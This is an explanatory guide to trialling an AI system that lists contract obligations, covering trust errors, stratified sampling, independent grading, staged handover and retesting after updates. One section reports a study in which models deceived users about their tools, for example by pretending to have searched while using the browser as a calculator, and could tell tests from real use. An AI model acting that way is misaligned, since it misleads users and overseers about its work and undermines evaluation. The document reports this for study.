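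The order of correct and incorrect labels made no significant difference to novices, who overestimated the system either way. They presumably couldn't tell which labels were wrong, and nobody told them. A manager who can't spot a missing obligation is in the same position and will form a good first impression of an unreliable system.

Failures in real trials rarely all come at the start or the end, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The experts also had some reason for caution, because a system that has just made 21 mistakes in a row might do so again. Still, two managers who open the same ten contracts in different orders could easily form different opinions of the system.

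### The cost of expecting too much or too little

The harm from a wrong expectation depends on how serious a failure is. The next table is again based on the firm's usual mix of contracts and the assumption that each correct list saves one hour.

| What the firm hands over | Hours saved per 100 contracts, if a failure costs 4 hours | If a failure costs 49 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | −475 |
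| Short and medium contracts | 62.5 | −95 |
| Short contracts only | 47.5 | 25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If failures waste little time, the overconfident firm that hands everything to the AI loses 20 hours compared with the best choice, while the firm that gives up after one silly mistake loses 62.5. If failures waste a lot of time, the overconfident firm loses 500 hours and the firm that gives up loses only 25. Neither error is always worse, so a person who is simply told to be more sceptical may lose more than they gain.

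Overconfidence in an AI can also cancel out the benefit of improving it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker should spend less effort on each project and take on more of them. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little effort on each project, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI can reduce the total amount of successful work. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

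Suppose an old version of the contract system fails on 20% of contracts, and a careful clerk catches 80% of the faulty lists. Four in every hundred contracts end up with a faulty list. The new version fails on only 11.5%, but the clerk now trusts it, skims the lists and catches just 30% of the faulty ones. About eight in every hundred contracts now end up with a faulty list, twice as many as before, even though the system is better. These figures are invented, and Qi and Wang present a theory rather than an experiment, so neither shows how often this happens in real firms.

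### Whether experience corrects the errors

Experience improved people's estimates of AI performance in these experiments but didn't fully correct them. Participants in the trivia study adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and then changed them only slowly. After feedback on 15 sets, or 180 questions, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than people who had done equally well. Kelly and colleagues also found that estimates for individual topics stayed too close to the overall average, so participants still underestimated how strong the AI was on some topics and how weak it was on others.

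Slow learning may explain part of this. Biswas and colleagues asked participants in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, worked out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and calculated how far each result should move it. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as calculated. Suppose a manager expects the system to succeed on 80% of long contracts, as firmly as if that estimate came from ten earlier cases. The true rate is 60%, and six of the next ten long contracts pass. The manager should lower the estimate to 14/20, or 70%, but someone who makes only half that change would lower it to 75%.

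This is consistent with the finding that people react more to failures than to successes, because they can still react too little to both.

Practice at finding errors doesn't necessarily help either. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people work with an AI that judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Some of the 234 participants first practised finding faults in the AI's advice and explanations on eight examples, with feedback. They didn't become better at judging when to trust it, and they relied on it less. The researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have discouraged people. The advice was wrong in half the practice examples, so anyone who took them as typical would underestimate a system that was usually right.

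The 60-round experiment is more encouraging, because most participants ended up using the AI only where it was better. But it had just two kinds of problem, both clearly labelled, and participants saw the result of each choice immediately. Contracts differ in many unlabelled ways, and people may not discover a missed notice period until a supplier renews the deal a year later.

People also learn only from the work they hand over. Dreyfuss and Raux note that never using an AI is always a stable outcome, however good the AI is, because people who don't use it see no results that could change their minds. A manager who drops the system after one absurd list won't find out that it would have handled the next fifty short contracts correctly. If the manager instead trusts it completely and files every list unread, they will see few of its failures and can easily take the lack of complaints as further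 proof that it works.

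## How to run a trial that predicts the real task

A trial that predicts the firm's real results takes about a day, mostly spent choosing contracts and grading lists. It separates two jobs that a spot check usually mixes. Xingyu Zhao (2026) calls them debug testing and acceptance testing in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Debug testing looks for failures so that somebody can fix them, while acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Driving practice is like debug testing, because the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly, and the driving test is like acceptance testing.

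Fixing many faults may barely change the failure rate. In an old study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

### Find a broken set-up first

Easy cases belong at the start of a trial because they show whether the set-up works at all. The manager runs the system on four short contracts, covering each kind of file the firm receives, and looks for faults that would ruin all the results, such as failing to read scans, reading only the first few pages, or writing a summary instead of a list. A fault that affects half of all contracts, whatever their type, has a 94% chance of showing up at least once in four tries.

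The manager can change the prompt freely at this stage, because these results will not count. If a fault of this kind first appears halfway through the main trial, the manager began that trial too soon. The manager should then fix the fault and start again with new contracts.

### Describe the work and the failures it can bear

The manager then writes down what the system will do, how often each kind of case comes up, what counts as a failure and how many failures the firm can tolerate. Software engineers call the list of cases and their frequencies an operational profile. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, described how to draw one up in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993).

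In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives an example based on a real product that forwarded telephone calls. The testers divided 500 test cases in line with expected use. They gave 17% of them, or 85, to fax calls and picked at random among the different kinds of fax call. Musa reports that when AT&T applied the wider method to a telephone switching system, customers reported a tenth as many problems and system testing took half as long. This result covers one product and comes from the method's inventor, and matching tests to expected use was only part of what changed.

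The mix of tasks can also greatly affect how often a language model succeeds. Xingyu Zhao cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% the first kind and 10% the second would see 87% success, while a user with the opposite mix would see 59%.

Most firms can get the frequencies from their own records. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping cases that are about equally difficult, based on features such as the type of task and the evidence available. Length is enough for grouping the contracts, unless scans turn out to fail much more often than clean files of the same length. Asking the model to sort the cases is a bad idea, because in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, models that rated the difficulty of their own marking tasks called almost everything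 easy, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their errors.

The definition of failure should distinguish a missed notice period from a clumsy phrase. It should also cover escalations, such as a list containing "clause 14 is unclear, ask a lawyer". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts justified escalation as reliable behaviour, but escalation takes up a lawyer's time, so the manager should record it separately.

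The tolerable failure rate depends on the stakes. If a correct list saves one hour and a faulty one loses nine, the break-even failure rate is 10%. Under a similar rule from Musa, reproduced as a table in RIT course slides, a failure that costs $100 may happen once in 100 hours of operation, and one that costs $1,000 may happen once in about six weeks. Each line of the table works out to an expected loss of about a dollar an hour.

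Zhao suggests writing all of this as a claim that a trial could refute. In the paper's invented example, the owner of a customer-support system accepts it only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures in billing disputes is below 2.5%. That would take 119 conversations without a serious failure. If two colleagues read the firm's claim and disagree about whether a particular list would pass, the claim is still too vague to test.

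### Draw the cases from finished work

The manager lists last year's contracts that a lawyer has already read, groups them by length and uses a random number generator to pick some from each group. The sample should include the hardest contracts that anyone can grade. The sample is flawed if somebody replaces an awkward contract with a tidier one, or if half the contracts on the list are scans and none of those are picked. It can't include contracts that nobody has graded, and these may well be the hardest, so the manager should note what share of the work they make up.

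The lawyer's lists need to be kept where the system can't access them. If the system can search the firm's files, it may find the answer instead of working it out. A list that repeats the lawyer's phrasing suggests this has happened.

The best evidence that random past cases predict performance in use comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to forecast, before a model's release, how often it will misbehave, for example by deceiving users about its tools. The researchers took random conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used automated graders to find the share of bad replies, which was their forecast. After the release, they applied the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

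The researchers compared the random sample with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

For GPT-5.4, though, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as using the random sample, which was closer for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had really changed, the random sample was closer for eight. A firm that has used a system for months can therefore learn a lot from its own records, but a firm that has never used one has no earlier rates to rely on.

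The study supports drawing cases at random from real use, and preferably from one's own recent work. Forecasts based on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. The study is poor evidence of how accurate a 40-case trial would be, because it measured rare misbehaviour in single replies and drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

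### Fix the rules and match the conditions

Before the trial starts, the manager writes down the final prompt, the pass mark and the number of cases. The AI gets one attempt at each case. Without these rules, it is too easy to excuse a failure. *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, tells agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data. For the firm, this means contracts used to improve the prompt can't also count in the trial. If the prompt changes after case 12, the manager needs a fresh sample.

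The trial should use the same documents, tools, settings and model version as the real work. The worst forecast in the OpenAI study was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which let them separate errors due to the test set-up from errors due to different conversations. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without the set-up error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

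So ten good answers in a chat window are weak evidence about the same model inside the firm's document software. Results can also depend on whether tasks share a session. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and warn that their calculations don't hold otherwise. If the clerk will feed in 30 contracts one after another in a single conversation, the manager should test the model that way.

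Realistic cases also have the advantage that the model is less likely to recognize them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The researchers noticed that many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally trying out the model. Nobody knows whether a model would read a contract more carefully if it suspected a test, but a real contract with the usual request gives it little reason to suspect one.

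### Run the same material at two lengths

Long contracts differ from short ones in more than length, so a higher failure rate on them doesn't show that length is the cause. To test the effect of length, the manager gives the system only the first ten pages of five of the long contracts, then compares the obligations it finds with those it found on the same pages when it read the whole contract. The manager can check both sets of results against the same lawyer's list of obligations.

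Suppose those pages contain 100 obligations, and the system finds 97 when it sees only the excerpts but 88 when it sees the full contracts. The clauses are identical, so the extra text is the likely reason for the drop, as in the experiments with chains of sums. Splitting long contracts into parts might then help. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the 100 obligations come from only five contracts. The comparison is also unreliable if page 3 relies on a definition on page 35. The system may then do worse on the excerpt, and the manager should cut the contract somewhere else.

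### Have someone else grade the lists

The manager wants the system to work, or perhaps to fail, so someone else should do the grading. The Australian standard calls for some independence between testers and developers for the same reason. The grader can receive the system's and the lawyer's lists unlabelled, in the same format and in random order. Where the lists differ, the grader can check the contract, so that the lawyer's mistakes don't count against the system.

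The manager can plant errors to find out how often the grader misses them. If the manager deletes one obligation from each of ten correct lists and the grader notices eight of the deletions, the recorded failure rate is probably too low. A recorded rate of 10% would suggest a true rate of about 12.5%, assuming that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones and that the grader raises no false alarms. AI graders need the same check because they can favour longer answers or answers like their own. Xingyu Zhao points out that agreement between several graders can't reveal a bias they all share.

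### Forty contracts

The manager draws ten short contracts, 15 medium and 15 long. The results are:

| Contracts | Share of the work | Passed | Success rate | 95% interval | Share × success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% | 26% |
| Long | 20% | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 32 of 40 | 80% (raw) | | 88% (weighted) |

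Drawing separately from each group is called stratified sampling. The raw rate of 80% is too low as an estimate for the whole pile, because long contracts make up 38% of the trial and only 20% of the work. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each group's success rate by its share of the work and adding up the results:

0.5 × 10/10 + 0.3 × 13/15 + 0.2 × 9/15 = 0.88

The weights are only as accurate as the profile they come from. If long contracts were really 30% of the work and short ones 40%, the same results would give 84%.

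A random draw of 40 from the whole pile wouldn't need weights, but it would include only about eight long contracts, which is too few for a separate decision about them. Grouping also makes the overall estimate more precise. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains why: the differences between groups no longer add to the error, because the tester fixes how many cases come from each. With the true failure rates in this example, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and a purely random sample would need 71 contracts to match it. (Per hour of grading, most of that advantage disappears, because long contracts take longer to grade.)

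The gain depends on how well the groups separate good results from bad. In a test on essays, *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) cut the variance by 26% by grouping the essays by length and model-predicted score. Nearly all of that reduction came from the grouping itself rather than from choosing the best number of essays per group. A manager who doesn't know where the failures are can follow *ReLE* (2026), which starts with a small pilot in every group and then adds cases where the results vary most.

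The usual formula for the uncertainty of a weighted estimate sums each group's squared share times p(1 − p)/n, then takes the square root. Here that gives 3.7 points, and a 95% interval of 81% to 95%. But p is 100% for the short contracts, so p(1 − p) is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty for half of the firm's work. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) gives the same warning about groups whose sampled results are all the same. Ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on short contracts, which would lower the overall figure to 75%.

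One way around this is to assume, before looking at the results, that every success rate is equally likely for each group. The estimates become 11/12, 14/17 and 10/17, and the weighted total becomes 82%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 91%. This range better reflects how much 40 contracts can establish. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated trials of 3 to 100 questions. In small trials, only intervals of this kind and the Wilson interval, which the table uses for the separate groups, contained the true success rate about as often as they should.

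### A decision for each length

At an 88% success rate, giving the AI every contract would leave the firm about 20 hours worse off per 100 contracts, because the 88 successes would save 88 hours and the 12 failures would lose 108. The firm can make a better decision by using the separate results.

- **Long contracts stay with the lawyer.** Even at the favourable end of the interval, the system fails on 20% of them, twice the tolerable rate.
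- **Medium contracts get a draft from the system and a full check by a person.** The failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. If it is really close to 10%, settling the matter could take hundreds of contracts, and the answer would hardly matter because the firm would roughly break even either way.
- **Short contracts are nearly ready.** Nineteen more without a failure would bring the upper limit below 10%. A system with a 1% failure rate would manage this 83% of the time.

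Those 19 contracts are a good use of easy cases because the manager will apply the result only to other short contracts. They would also narrow the overall interval to about 77% to 92%. If a failure took up 49 hours instead of nine, none of the three groups would be close to reliable enough to leave unread.

The manager then tries deliberately difficult contracts, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises testers to examine representative conditions first and then probe the boundaries. These might include a contract with two contradictory payment dates or one with a missing appendix. The results show what kinds of failure to watch for, but they aren't counted in the 88%.

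### Work that nobody can grade cheaply

Suppose the firm also has 100-page framework agreements, which take a lawyer a day to read and have no finished lists of obligations. The manager can still check parts of the result. If the system has to cite a clause for every obligation, a clerk can confirm the entries quickly. To look for omissions, a lawyer can read ten pages chosen at random and see whether the list includes every obligation on them, which takes about a tenth of the time of a full reading. These checks won't catch an obligation that arises only from reading two distant clauses together, so a failure is stronger evidence about the system than a pass.

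An AI grader can mark everything while people mark only a sample, but that sample still has to be fairly large. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews this requires. Shifting human reviews to where the AI grader was less reliable reduced the number needed by at most 12.9%, even when the grader was far better on one group than on the other.

Running the system in parallel with a person is slower but more informative. The lawyer does the work as usual, without seeing the system's list, and somebody compares the two lists afterwards. The firm uses only the lawyer's version. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) places this "shadow mode" between laboratory tests and normal use, and calls for written criteria for moving from each stage to the next. The cases are whatever work arrives, so nobody has to select a representative mix. The weakness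 is that if the lawyer and the system both miss an obligation, their lists agree and the miss looks like a success.

### Handing over gradually

The firm can now gradually check fewer of the lists for short contracts. Suppose it receives 100 contracts a month, 50 of them short. In the first month a clerk checks all 50 lists against the contracts, in the second month half of them, and from then on one in five. The clerk must choose the lists for these audits at random. Checking lists that look suspicious is sensible too, but the clerk should record those results separately because including them would exaggerate the failure rate.

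Auditing one list in five reveals problems slowly. If the failure rate jumped from 1% to 10%, ten audits a month would have a 65% chance of finding at least one failure within a month and an 88% chance within two. After two months, about ten faulty lists would have gone out.

A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents arguments about whether a failure was bad luck. The firm might return to full checks after two failures in any batch of 20 audits. If the true failure rate were 1%, a batch would trigger the rule only 1.7% of the time, as a false alarm. At 10%, a batch would trigger it 61% of the time, and at 25%, almost always.

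For medium contracts, where a person checks every draft, the firm can count how often that person changes something. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the British government's shared testing framework, calls this the override rate and treats a high one as a sign of poor performance or low trust. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the lists are good or that nobody is reading them. The firm could find out which by planting a few errors in the lists. The framework also warns that people who only check an AI's work may gradually lose the skill to do it, which is a reason to keep giving the clerk some contracts to read from scratch.

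### After an update

An update after the trial can make its results a poor guide to the real task. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons results from particular AI tests are hard to generalize. A new prompt, search tool or supplier template can matter as much as a new model.

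The manager should keep the 40 contracts and run the new version on them. The Australian standard calls this back-to-back testing in *Test for intended and unintended consequences*. Suppose the old version passed 32 contracts and the new one passes 33. That sounds like a small improvement, but the new version might have fixed four long contracts and broken three short ones:

0.5 × 7/10 + 0.3 × 13/15 + 0.2 × 13/15 = 0.78

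The raw rate has risen from 80% to 82.5%, while the weighted estimate has fallen from 88% to 78%. The manager should look at which contracts' results changed, not only at the total. Some results will change by chance, so it helps to have run the old version twice and counted how many differed. The firm should also replace some of the 40 contracts from time to time, because a prompt adjusted to fix failures on those contracts will do better on them than on new ones.

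### What it costs, and when a spot check is enough

The time estimates below assume that comparing the AI's list with the lawyer's takes three minutes for a short contract, six for a medium one and 12 for a long one. Checking the 40 contracts from scratch would take about 21 hours instead of five, which is the main reason to use contracts the lawyer has already reviewed.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
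| Four easy contracts to test the set-up | Under half an hour |
| Writing the profile and drawing the sample | About 2 hours |
| Grading 40 contracts | 5 hours |
| Nineteen more short contracts | 1 hour |
| Five excerpts for the comparison of lengths | About 1 hour |
| Running in parallel, per 100 contracts | 9.5 hours, with no time saved meanwhile |
| Auditing one short contract in five | 50 minutes a month |
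| Retesting after an update | 5 hours |

With 100 contracts a month, handing over the short ones saves about 45 hours a month at the true failure rate, which makes up for the time spent on the trial in about a week. A firm with 20 contracts a year would save nine hours a year, roughly as many as the trial takes. It would do better to check every list or carry on without the system.

The published guidance consistently recommends matching the effort to the risk. Boban contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with a system that diagnoses illness. Under NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, each organization builds its test around its own objectives. This kind of guidance is based mainly on experience with other software and on general principles. The British framework and the Australian standard don't report whether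 the systems that passed later performed as expected.

A spot check is enough when a failure does little harm and is easy to notice, as when someone asks for ten possible product names and throws away nine. It is also enough when a person will check every answer anyway and can do so quickly, or when the only question is which of two models writes the more readable email. The manager who tried ten short contracts could reasonably have started using the system on short contracts that afternoon, with a clerk checking every list against the original. Each check would have taken five minutes, and after a month the firm would have had 50 more graded cases.
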